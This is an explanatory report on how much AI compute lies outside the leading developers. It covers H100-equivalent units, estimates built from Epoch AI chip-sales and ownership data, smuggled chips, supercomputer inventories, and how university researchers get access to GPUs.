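# AI compute held outside the leading developers: universities, governments, smaller labs and other actors

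## What AI compute is and who holds it

AI compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips used to train and run AI systems. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for drawing images, though some large companies also design their own, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). These chips have an advantage over ordinary processors because they can do many calculations at once. Most of the arithmetic behind AI can be split into small calculations that run at the same time, as Dean explains in *Compute Forecast* (2025). A few US and Chinese companies use such chips to build the most capable AI systems. Many other companies, governments and universities also own or rent them, and what they can do depends first on how much compute they have and whether they own or rent it.

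Developers use the chips mainly for training and inference. Training produces a model. The developer feeds text, images or other data to a neural network, which is a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, and the chips gradually change the weights to improve the network's predictions. Training takes more computation when the model has more weights or the body of data is larger. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write code. One answer takes very little computation compared with a training run. Sastry, Heim and colleagues suggested in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that a single copy of a model might need only a few dozen chips, but a popular service needs thousands because it has to run many copies at once.

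Whether training or inference takes more compute depends on whose chips are counted. Sastry and colleagues wrote that most AI compute went to inference, and cited estimates of 80 to 90 per cent from Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, and 90 per cent from Amazon's cloud business. Inference has a smaller share in newer figures from the leading developers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the world's stock of AI hardware, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and R&D in 2025. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Only $2.38 billion of that went on serving paying customers, and at least 66 per cent went on training, research and internal use. Both sets of figures may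 be right, because the older estimates cover all the customers of Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business, while the newer ones cover single companies developing their next model.

Research also needs compute beyond the training runs that end in a product. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs. An organisation with just enough chips to repeat another developer's training run would therefore lack the compute to work out the method itself.

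### The H100-equivalent

Because chips differ so much in speed, a bare count of them is of little use. Analysts therefore convert every chip into a number of Nvidia H100s, a GPU that was the standard for AI work in 2024:

H100-equivalents (H100e) = number of chips × (peak operations per second of one chip ÷ peak operations per second of one H100)

Epoch AI measures a chip's peak rate in dense 8-bit operations, which are calculations on numbers stored in eight binary digits, done without the shortcut some chips use to skip zeros. If a chip does not support 8-bit operations, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit rate. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI estimates that a developer with 1 million H100e could carry out dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time.

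Other forecasters define the unit a little differently. Dean uses "total processing performance", which is about 15,800 for an H100, and excludes chips rated below 4,000, meaning those weaker than the A100, Nvidia's best chip of 2021. This cut-off could matter for a holder with old chips, though it hardly matters for a company that buys new ones every year.

A more serious weakness of the unit is that it measures peak speed, so two holders with equal totals may have quite different capabilities in practice. Dean assumes that training achieves about 40 per cent of the rated speed. For inference he uses memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, because it can limit the speed of a running model more than arithmetic does. The connections between chips also matter. Large training runs work best on chips that are close together, so ten thousand H100e in one building can handle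 runs that would be difficult on the same number spread over fifty sites.

Companies usually announce data centres in megawatts of electric power, so it helps to have a rough conversion from power to compute. OpenAI reported about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI put its compute at about 1.7 million H100e, or roughly 1.1 kilowatts per H100e. The ratio falls as chips improve, and Dean expected it to be about half a kilowatt by 2027.

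### Owners, users and hosts

An AI chip's owner, user and host can be three different parties. The owner controls the hardware, the user runs work on it, and the host is the country where it is located. OpenAI, for example, owns very little of the compute it uses. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), it rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips. Large American cloud companies also commonly build data centres abroad.

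A data centre's owner, user and host can all be different parties, as a site at Narvik in northern Norway shows. In July 2025 OpenAI announced a data centre there under the name Stargate Norway. The British company Nscale would build it and own it equally with the Norwegian group Aker. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* gave a target of 100,000 Nvidia GPUs by the end of 2026, with OpenAI as one of the first customers. OpenAI held talks with Nscale but never reached an agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). In April 2026 Nscale (2026), by then in sole charge of the project, announced that it would install more than 30,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips at Narvik for Microsoft in 2027. ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company would still use compute in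 Norway by working with Microsoft, as it already did elsewhere.

All this is still a plan. Fenstad reports in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (2026) that builders have started on three buildings with a combined 100 megawatts and expect to finish in 2027. He names OpenAI, not Microsoft, as the customer. If the plan holds, Nscale will own the chips, Microsoft will rent them, OpenAI will run some of its work on them and Norway will host them. Dean projected in 2025 that one Rubin chip would match about six H100s, which would make the 30,000 chips equivalent to about 180,000 H100e. That amount would appear under Nscale in a list of owners, partly under OpenAI in a list of users, and under Norway in a list of countries. Adding figures from different lists therefore risks counting the same chips twice.

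The three positions also bring different powers. Whoever physically has a chip can shut out its user, most crudely by disconnecting the network cable or the power supply, as Sastry and colleagues observe. The user chooses what to run on it, within the terms of the contract. The host country sets the law and much of the price of electricity, and both can determine whether a project goes ahead. OpenAI, for example, paused a similar scheme in Britain in April 2026, citing regulation and energy prices, ITPro reported.

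Trouble in the host country also affects a cluster's owner and users. The Emirati company G42 is building Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster near Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI, Oracle and others. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the country in March 2026, and the government has since begun to redesign the larger campus that contains the project as a network of smaller, defended sites, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were due in 2026, but by late October it was unclear how far the work had progressed.

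None of the three terms is perfectly precise. A cloud company may share ownership of a data centre with outside investors, in which case Epoch AI informally assigns the chips to the company that controls them. "User" is even harder to define. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models on their own clouds and share the revenue, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calls it debatable whether the chips used to provide this access should count towards the developer's total.

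### Leading developers and other holders

The leading developers are the largest US and Chinese companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. The US list usually has five companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab (Meta Superintelligence Labs) and xAI, now SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers these five. Epoch AI's definition would also include the leading Chinese labs, but its researchers know the American industry better and have not yet added them. Subtracting only the five American companies' compute from the total therefore leaves a remainder that includes large Chinese companies. According to Dean, China's four big owners of compute are ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu.

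Google DeepMind and Meta's lab belong to much larger companies and cannot use all the compute those companies own. Google, for example, rents some of its chips to outside customers and uses others for search and for choosing advertisements. Google and Meta are hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres, along with Microsoft, Amazon and, in some counts, Oracle. Including Oracle, the hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five leading American developers together probably use less than half of it. Much of the hyperscalers' compute must therefore go to their other products or to paying customers of every size.

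Beyond the hyperscalers, the largest group of owners is probably the neoclouds, newer and smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Epoch AI names CoreWeave as the biggest, with 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity, and counts Nebius, Nscale and Lambda among dozens of others. Neoclouds' customers include OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, so a leading developer may be using chips that a neocloud owns.

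Smaller labs train their own models with much less money. They include the French company Mistral and many Chinese developers, each of which had less than $1 billion in annual revenue in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*. Some ordinary firms also buy chips to keep control of a model or keep their data private, but many more rent them from cloud providers.

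Some governments own AI compute. The United States, for example, owns supercomputers through its national laboratories and uses them for scientific simulation as well as AI. Other governments support projects that companies own. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for compute that non-US governments back for national purposes, and Epoch AI finds that companies appear to own most of it. Universities may own a cluster, rent from a cloud provider or apply for time on a national machine. Public compute is compute owned by a government body or a university. Several governments have set up programmes to share it with researchers, including the National AI Research Resource in the United States and EuroHPC in the European Union.

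### Why forecasters count chips

Forecasters follow these shares because compute limits who can train advanced models, run them for many users and test them. The compute that went into notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010 onwards, according to figures that Sastry and colleagues drew from Epoch AI, while the computation a dollar buys doubled only every two years or more. Developers made up the difference by spending more money on more chips, and performance improved fairly steadily as the runs grew. The first groups to reproduce GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, either had a lot of compute or had large grants from someone who did. Sastry and colleagues also worried that researchers outside industry would do less to verify companies' claims, since some experiments are impossible on a small budget.

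Outsiders can also measure an actor's share of compute. Sastry and eighteen co-authors, several of them then at OpenAI, argued this in February 2024 by comparing chips with the other ingredients of AI: data, algorithms and skilled people. A large cluster is hard to hide because it uses so much power. Twenty thousand H100s draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and developers have since begun planning single clusters of a gigawatt. A chip can serve only one job at a time, so its holder can deny it to others, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, but nobody has a comparable measure of a researcher's talent.

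The supply chain is also narrow. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A government with influence over either company has a kind of control over the chip supply that it could never have over ideas.

The paper lists weak points in its own argument. An owner can put a data centre underground, and even a visible one gives no sign of what is running inside. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, and some specialised models could be dangerous at a small scale. A thief who copies a trained model's weights needs relatively few chips to use it. For these reasons, and to protect privacy, the paper advises regulators to leave small-scale compute alone. Its argument is therefore strongest for the big sites of hyperscalers and neoclouds, and much weaker for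 a few hundred chips in a university basement, which are hard to spot from outside and could still run a copied model.

Anyone who models the future of AI has to decide whether to treat compute holders outside the leading group as passive or active participants. A passive participant is modelled as a fixed share of the total or as a price-taker, a buyer that pays the going rate for chips and cannot change it. Its holdings may grow or shrink, but its choices don't affect what others do. Dean treats most small holders this way. He groups them under "Rest of the US" and "Rest of the world" and projects that bigger buyers will partly crowd them out. In his model, neither group can turn a customer away or pool its chips with a neighbour's. An active participant has goals and makes choices to which others must respond. If a model treated Norway as active, the Norwegian government could attach conditions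 to the work that runs at Narvik, and Nscale, Microsoft and OpenAI would each have to decide whether to accept them or take the chips elsewhere.

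## How the share outside the leading developers is estimated

Nobody keeps a register of the world's AI chips. Most chip companies do not publish exact sales, and OpenAI is the only leading developer that has published the total power of its data centres over several years. Researchers therefore estimate the world total, subtract the large holders they can identify, and treat the rest as everyone else's share. The result depends heavily on whom they subtract. About a fifth of the world's AI compute remains after subtracting the largest owners, but probably more than half does after subtracting only what the five leading American developers use.

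Both calculations start from Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales, ownership and use. The ownership estimates divide the chips sold among owners, and some of the use estimates divide one owner's chips among users, so an error in the sales figures can affect all three.

### From sales to owners

Chip companies report their revenue even when they do not report how many chips they sold. Epoch AI splits the AI revenue of Nvidia and AMD, a smaller American rival, among their chip models and uses estimated prices to calculate how many of each were sold. It relies on Amazon's statements for Amazon's Trainium chips and on outside analysts for Chinese company Huawei's Ascend chips. It then converts all the chip counts to H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100e in January 2026. The later estimate for the end of 2025 is around 20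 million, of which Nvidia sold more than 13 million.

The next step is to assign the chips to owners. This is easy for chips that a company designs for itself, so Epoch AI assigns all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. It assigns all of Huawei's chips to Chinese companies as a group. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because the company has many customers and sells to many of them through server manufacturers. However, Nvidia tells investors what fraction of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers, and this was usually about half from 2024 to early 2026.

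Epoch AI divides that half among the hyperscalers using financial analysts' estimates. Analysts at Bloomberg, for example, attributed 19 per cent of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft. Data centres brought in about 88 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, so Microsoft's share of data-centre revenue was about 21 per cent. Epoch AI then compares the shares with each company's capital spending. If Meta had kept its 2024 share of 11 per cent, Nvidia chips would have become a smaller part of its capital spending in 2025, which is implausible because Meta was rapidly expanding its AI data centres. Epoch AI therefore raised Meta's share to about 13 per cent. Its other estimates for 2025 are 21 per cent for Microsoft, 9 per cent each for Amazon and Google, and 7 to 8 per cent for Oracle.

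A share of revenue is not quite a share of chips, because the hyperscalers pay less for each one. If they buy a fraction *h* of all chips at a discount *d*, the number of chips they get for a dollar, compared with the average buyer, is:

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With *h* at one half and a discount of 5 to 10 per cent, the result is 1.03 to 1.06. Epoch AI multiplies the hyperscalers' chip counts by this factor.

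For xAI and CoreWeave, Epoch AI works from data centres instead of revenue. CoreWeave reported adding 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts in 2024, or about 1,470 watts per GPU including the rest of the server equipment. In 2025 it reported only megawatts, which rose from 360 to 850. To estimate how many chips the extra power supplied, Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave bought the same mix of new chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China. It estimates that CoreWeave had 781,000 H100e running at the end of 2025, or about 852,000 including chips waiting for a data centre. At typical rental prices, the estimated fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025. CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion, which suggests the estimate is probably close.

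### What the uncertainty ranges mean

Epoch AI uses simulation to produce a range for most of its figures. The researchers choose a plausible range for each uncertain input, such as the number of chips Nvidia sold in a quarter or the time CoreWeave took to install them. A program picks a random value from each range, calculates the result, and repeats this many times (10,000 for CoreWeave). Epoch AI publishes the middle result as its estimate and the middle 90 per cent of results as the range. For Google's TPUs, the range is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e.

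Such a range covers only the uncertainty that the researchers built into the model. CoreWeave's range is narrow, from 811,000 to 866,000 H100e, but it depends on the assumption that CoreWeave's purchases followed Nvidia's overall sales. If CoreWeave bought more of the newest chips than other customers did, the true figure could lie outside the range. The researchers use wider input ranges where they have less evidence. For example, only one research firm, Omdia, has estimated who bought AMD's main AI chip in 2024, and it put Meta's share at about half. Epoch AI lets that share vary between 30 and 60 per cent for 2025.

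The ranges can also mislead a reader who compares two companies. If Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch AI estimates, Microsoft and Meta probably both own more than estimated. Epoch AI warns that their ranges could therefore overlap even if Microsoft almost certainly owns more than Meta.

### What remains after the largest owners

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent and xAI roughly 3 per cent. Subtraction gives the ownership remainder:

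100% − 71% − 5% − 3% = 21%

The calculation works only if all the percentages refer to the same total. Epoch AI also puts the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia chips at around 60 per cent. Their share of all chips is larger because Google and Amazon also own chips they design themselves. Adding just Google's TPUs, about 3.7 million H100e, to the 13 million that Nvidia sold raises the hyperscalers' share to about 69 per cent.

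Epoch AI describes xAI's 550,000 H100e as about 3 per cent of Nvidia's sales, but they would be about 4 per cent of Nvidia's 13 million H100e. They are 2.75 per cent of the 20 million H100e of all makes, so 3 per cent is the right number to subtract here.

The remaining 21 per cent is about 4.2 million H100e. CoreWeave accounts for 0.85 million, which leaves a little over 3.3 million for everyone else. Epoch AI's separate figure for Nvidia chips gives almost the same result, with owners it cannot identify holding roughly a quarter of Nvidia's 13 million, or about 3.25 million. The totals are therefore consistent, but this is not independent confirmation because both figures come from the same data.

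Epoch AI has no full breakdown of these last 3.3 million, which it labels "Other", but thinks neoclouds may own most of them. Sovereign AI projects brought in 15 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, with most of the demand from Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain. Neoclouds own many of these projects, so the two groups overlap. "Other" also includes Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100e in September 2025, and American national laboratories, which buy an AMD chip for scientific computing. Universities and small firms are in this group too, and the method cannot separate them from a neocloud with a hundred thousand chips.

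The share owned outside the leading developers is larger than the remaining fifth, because Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are among the largest owners but are not on the usual list of leading developers. Of the companies that are on the American list or own a lab that is, Google owns about 5 million H100e, Meta 2.3 million and xAI 0.55 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic own very little. Together they own about 39 per cent of the world total, so other companies and institutions own about 61 per cent. Most of that belongs to large cloud companies, which rent much of it to OpenAI and Anthropic.

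Ownership became more concentrated between early 2024 and the end of 2025, but that trend may have reversed in the latest quarter. For the three months to January 2026, Nvidia reported that its top five customers accounted for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue and that its other customers had led the growth. Epoch AI, which had estimated the same five companies' share at nearly 60 per cent earlier in 2025, lowered its estimate to 53 per cent for that quarter.

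### Smuggled and missing chips

The 5 per cent for Chinese companies covers only chips they bought through official channels, so it leaves out chips smuggled into China despite US export restrictions. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. Its middle estimate for Nvidia chips that Chinese customers have bought officially since 2022 is 400,000 H100e, so the smuggled chips may well provide more computing power than the legal ones.

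Nvidia would have recorded the smuggled chips as ordinary sales to other buyers. Epoch AI assumes that these buyers were not hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI, because most of the chips seem to have passed through server assemblers or small Asian cloud companies. The chips are probably part of the remainder of 21 per cent. Moving them to China would raise its share to between about 6.5 and 13 per cent and lower the remainder, which includes independent firms and institutions, to between about 13 and 19.5 per cent. Chinese companies also legally rent chips abroad. ByteDance, for instance, rents chips from Oracle, but these still count as Oracle's.

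The ownership figures cover only chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. They leave out the hundreds of thousands of chips that Meta has designed and installed for its own use, and chips from Cambricon, a Chinese designer that Epoch AI has since added to its sales data. Including Meta's chips would raise the hyperscalers' share a little, and including Cambricon's would raise China's. The totals also exclude Nvidia's own stock of finished and unfinished goods, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

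The assumption that Google owns every TPU will soon be wrong. Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of TPUs through Broadcom, Google's partner in designing them, and Epoch AI expects Anthropic to own 10 to 20 per cent of the TPUs made in 2026. Anthropic, a leading developer that has so far rented nearly all its compute, would then become a large owner.

### How much the leading developers use

Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates of use count the compute that each of the five American labs had available at the end of 2025.

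| Lab | Middle estimate (H100e) | 90 per cent range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The evidence behind these numbers varies in quality. Epoch AI bases its figure for OpenAI on the 1.9 gigawatts of power that the company reported. It converts this into chips of each type by assuming that OpenAI's providers bought the same mix of Nvidia chips as the market outside China. It also allows a 10 per cent chance that the 1.9 gigawatts included cooling and other building equipment, which would mean fewer chips. As a check, it repeated the estimate using the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025. At the rental prices of the time,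 this gave 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million from power.

Anthropic has not published a comparable figure, so Epoch AI uses a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. A rival's estimate is weak evidence. By that figure, Anthropic had about three-quarters as much compute as OpenAI, measured by power, but its reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or it may have paid less per chip because it relied heavily on Amazon's and Google's designs. Amazon's large campus in Indiana partly supports the memo's figure. Epoch AI estimates that the campus alone gave Anthropic about 470,000 H100e, and Anthropic rented many other chips elsewhere.

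DeepMind's figure depends most on judgement. Google owned about 5 million H100e, and Epoch AI assumes that 69 per cent of them were running. Google's chief financial officer said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business. DeepMind's share of that half is not zero, because the cloud business also runs Gemini, DeepMind's main family of models, for corporate customers. Epoch AI's middle guess is that DeepMind's work took 35 per cent of the cloud half and 57 per cent of the other half, or 46 per cent of the whole:

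5.0 million × 0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 1.6 million H100e

The two guesses could be very inaccurate. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, attributed about 40 per cent of Google's compute to DeepMind's training alone. If this is right, adding inference for the public would put DeepMind's total well above the middle estimate.

Meta's figure has a similar weakness. Epoch AI assumes that Meta's lab used about half of Meta's running chips and that most of the rest ran recommender systems, which choose posts and advertisements for each user. Industry analysts estimated in mid-2025 that 50 to 60 per cent of Meta's GPUs served these systems, but only in passing on a podcast. SpaceXAI is easier to estimate because it did most of its work at two large sites in Memphis whose chip counts the company has published. Even so, Epoch AI's documentation now lists 635,000 H100e, while the announcement listed 615,000.

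### What remains after the leading developers

The five middle estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Turning this into a share requires an estimate of how many of the world's chips were running. A chip maker such as Nvidia records a sale when it delivers the hardware, often to a company that assembles servers. The servers must then be shipped to a data centre and installed. CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later in the year it cut the time to weeks. At other companies, many of Nvidia's GB200 systems stood unused for months in early 2025 because their racks overheated.

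Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives three possible world totals for the end of 2025. About 20 million H100e had been sold. If chips took one quarter to enter service, about 16 million were running, and if they took two quarters, about 12 million were. The five labs' share changes accordingly:

- 6.1 ÷ 20 = 31 per cent of chips sold
- 6.1 ÷ 16 = 38 per cent of chips running after a one-quarter lag
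- 6.1 ÷ 12 = 51 per cent of chips running after a two-quarter lag

The middle figure is the best guide. The 31 per cent is too low because it compares the labs' running chips with everyone's purchases, including chips still in boxes. The 51 per cent is too high because a longer lag would reduce not only the world total but also Epoch AI's estimates for DeepMind and Meta, which already assume a lag of about one quarter. With a two-quarter lag, DeepMind's figure falls to about 1.3 million and Meta's to about 0.8 million. The five labs then have about 5.6 million H100e, or 47 per cent of 12 million. OpenAI's figure would also fall somewhat, because fewer of the newest chips would have reached it. Even with a slow rollout, therefore, slightly more than half of running compute is probably outside the five labs.

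Errors in the lab estimates matter about as much as the lag. The five labs would together use about 4.3 million H100e, or 27 per cent of 16 million, if all were at the bottom of their ranges, and about 8.8 million, or 55 per cent, if all were at the top. All five estimates are unlikely to be wrong by that much in the same direction, but the labs could conceivably use more than half.

Using the same lag for every chip is also a simplification. Suppose two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start work at once. Because sales are growing fast, the chips that start at once would be a large part of the total in operation, and a model that delayed every chip by a year would miss them.

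Cloud companies also sell the labs' models, which makes the labs' share harder to estimate. Epoch AI counts the chips that run Anthropic's models on other companies' clouds, because Anthropic pays for them, but it probably does not count those that run OpenAI's models on Microsoft's. Including Microsoft's chips would add at most about a quarter to OpenAI's total, which would raise the five labs' share from 38 to about 41 per cent.

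Assuming a one-quarter lag, nearly 10 million H100e were running outside the five labs. Some of these chips belonged to the labs' parent companies. Epoch AI's middle estimates imply that Meta used about 0.8 million H100e for its recommender systems and other core business, and that Google used about 0.7 million for advertising, search and other internal work outside DeepMind. Together, these uses accounted for almost a tenth of the world's running compute. Chinese companies had perhaps another 0.8 million, if they installed chips as quickly as everyone else.

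That leaves more than 7 million H100e unexplained. Epoch AI does not break them down, but it names several likely uses. Customers of the large clouds and neoclouds include second- and third-tier developers of language models. Many companies run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others use AI chips to generate images and sound, or for biology and robotics. Microsoft and Amazon also have their own labs, and Epoch AI does not know how much compute they use. Some of the 7 million may have been idle, since the estimates measure the chips available to each user, not how much they were used.

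### Processing rate or electric power

China's share is about 5 per cent measured by processing rate but about 11.5 per cent measured by electric power, according to the compute forecast of *Europe 2031*, a scenario about Europe's future in AI that builds on Dean's earlier forecast. Both figures come from Epoch AI's data on chip owners. They differ because China relies more on Huawei's chips, which use more electricity for the same amount of computation. The two shares imply that Chinese-owned chips draw about two and a half times as much power per H100e as the rest of the world's.

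The two units suit different purposes. Europe 2031 uses power because governments have to plan electricity grids, and because it mainly compares Europe with the United States, which use equally efficient chips. Power is a poor guide to how large a model China could train. The H100e is better for that, although it can understate how well a chip runs a finished model. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under US export rules. The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's raw speed, but its fast memory lets it perform about as well on some inference work.

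World totals in gigawatts are also hard to compare because they may cover different equipment. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that Epoch AI's first sales estimate was just over 10 gigawatts. Europe 2031 puts the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. Part of the gap is probably because Epoch AI counts only the rated power of the chips, while a whole data centre draws roughly twice as much.

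### Counting supercomputers one by one

A different approach is to find individual machines and add them up. Pilz and colleagues did this for AI supercomputers, which they defined as systems of AI chips on a single campus with at least 1 per cent of the performance of the world's leading system at the time. They ran automated web searches for every 12-day period from January 2019 to March 2025 and used a language model to extract machine names from more than 20,000 websites. They also drew on company announcements, a list of notable AI models, and the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers. After they removed planned systems, likely duplicates and doubtful cases, 470 machines remained.

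This method can show where a machine is and who owns it, which chip sales cannot, but its coverage is incomplete. The researchers compared their totals with estimates of chip production and company holdings, and concluded that they had found only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Coverage also varied widely by chip and owner. They found between 20 and 37 per cent of Nvidia's H100s and H200s but less than 4 per cent of Google's TPUs. They found about 43 per cent of the H100s owned by Meta, under 5 per cent of those owned by Google and none of those owned by Apple.

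The researchers probably found a much larger part of the public machines than of the private ones. Governments usually publish details of what they buy, and the Top500, which depends on voluntary entries, has traditionally consisted largely of government-funded systems. A company may want to hide its capacity from competitors, or may announce only its biggest site. This difference can distort the estimated shares a great deal. If the researchers had found half of all public compute but only 15 per cent of private compute, a public share of 15 per cent in their data would correspond to a true share of about 5 per cent.

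Small machines are also missing because they fall below the size threshold, which was about 2,000 H100e by March 2025. A university cluster of several hundred chips would not count, even if its owner had described it in full. The sales method does include such clusters, but it doesn't show them separately from the rest of "Other".

The United States hosted about 75 per cent of the recorded performance in March 2025, measured by 16-bit speed, and China hosted about 15 per cent. In H100e, the machines in the United States totalled 850,000, those in China 110,000 and those in the European Union 50,000. The American lead over China is thus about five to one by 16-bit speed but nearly eight to one in H100e, probably because H100e also reflects fast 8-bit calculation, which more of the American chips support.

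China's 15 per cent here is compatible with its 5 per cent in Epoch AI's ownership data because the first covers machines located in China in early 2025, while the second covers chips that Chinese companies had officially bought by the end of that year. Only the first can include smuggled chips. The uneven coverage adds to the uncertainty, since the researchers missed most of Google's chips and nearly all the chips Nvidia made for China. But a comparison with an estimate by the market research firm IDC supports their Chinese total, which was between 10 and 20 per cent of IDC's figure in each year from 2020 to 2024, about the same coverage as for the world as a whole. The European Union's machines made up about 5 per cent of the recorded 16-bit performance, close to the 5 per cent of power that Europe 2031 estimates for Europe from its own list of data centres.

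The table sets the main results side by side. All are for the end of 2025 unless it gives another date.

| Question asked | Method | Resulting share |
|---|---|---|
| How much do the five hyperscalers own? | Epoch AI: chip sales divided among owners, in H100e | 71% |
| How much do owners other than the hyperscalers, Chinese companies and xAI have? | Subtraction from the same data | About 21%, or 13–19.5% without smuggled chips |
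| How much do owners other than Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have? | Subtraction from the same data | About 61% |
| How much compute do the five leading American labs not use? | Epoch AI: five estimates of use, subtracted from the world total | 69% of chips sold; 62% of chips running after a one-quarter lag; 49–53% after two quarters |
| How much do Chinese companies own? | Europe 2031, from Epoch AI's ownership data | About 5% by processing rate, 11.5% by power |
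| Which countries host AI supercomputers? | Pilz and colleagues: count of known machines, March 2025, by 16-bit speed | United States about 75%, China about 15%, all others about 10% |

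## Universities: how much compute researchers can use

Chip-sales data do not show universities separately, so the best evidence on their compute comes from surveys and inventories of academic machines. A typical academic can use about four GPUs for a few days at a time, even at a university that owns hundreds. Four GPUs are enough for much published AI research and for many independent tests of companies' models, but no university has nearly enough compute to repeat the training of a frontier model.

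### How researchers get access to chips

The simplest source of compute is a machine owned by the researcher's own group. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) put the price of an RTX 3090, a desktop GPU, at $1,300, compared with $19,000 for an A100 and $30,000 for an H100. A professor at an American liberal arts college told them the college had no cluster, only four RTX 3090s in one desktop computer.

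Many universities also run a campus cluster, which researchers from several departments share. A user requests a number of GPUs for a set time, and a scheduling program such as Slurm holds the job in a queue until enough are free. The program stops any job that runs past its time limit, so researchers running a long experiment have to save its progress and queue again. One academic told Khandelwal and colleagues that the wait could be two to three days, and another said it was much longer before deadlines. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (Kitaeff, Betbeder-Matibet and colleagues, 2025) reports that some Australian universities give priority in the queue to researchers who help pay for the cluster.

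Universities can also pool their machines. Empire AI, a shared computing project in New York, has two machines, Alpha and Beta, that share a Slurm job-scheduling system, according to *Alpha + Beta hardware (fall 2025)* (Harrison, 2025). Academics can apply for time on national machines too. In the United States, the ACCESS programme approves small requests quickly, but researchers must compete for large ones, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026).

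Companies give academics access to their models or cloud credits, which pay for rented chips. *After the Award* (2026), a paper on academic access to frontier AI, cites Google's cloud credit grants at Stanford and OpenAI's offer of ChatGPT for academic researchers. Few academics can rent chips without such credits. In 2024, 85 per cent of the academics whom Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed had no cloud budget. Buying chips was much cheaper than renting them for a university that could keep them in use. A server with eight A100s cost less than $200,000, while reserving one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. The purchase price probably leaves out electricity and staff, which would make the real difference smaller.

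So many people share each university cluster that its size is a poor guide to how much one person can use. The University of Florida (2025) installed 504 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs in its HiPerGator supercomputer, which has nearly 7,000 users, or about 14 for every new GPU. Kitaeff and colleagues counted 2,241 GPUs at eight Australian universities and the government research agency CSIRO in October 2024. CSIRO had 444 of them and the universities had about 1,800. The University of Queensland had one GPU for every twelve users, while Swinburne University had almost one per user, though some of Swinburne's were several generations old. A few heavy users can also take much of the capacity. At the University of New South Wales, one person accounted for 19 per cent of all jobs.

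Some clusters are closed to most of the university. Roth and Posner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany*, searched the websites of 102 German institutions that teach computer science and found 87 clusters at 63 of them. Of these clusters, 49 required an application tied to a research project, 12 required a peer-reviewed proposal, and 10 served only particular research groups. Nine required only a simple request, and seven were at least partly open to everyone at the institution. Only 20 clusters had documented use in teaching. Roth and Posner sorted most of the machines by number of CPU cores, so a German total in H100e cannot be calculated from their inventory.

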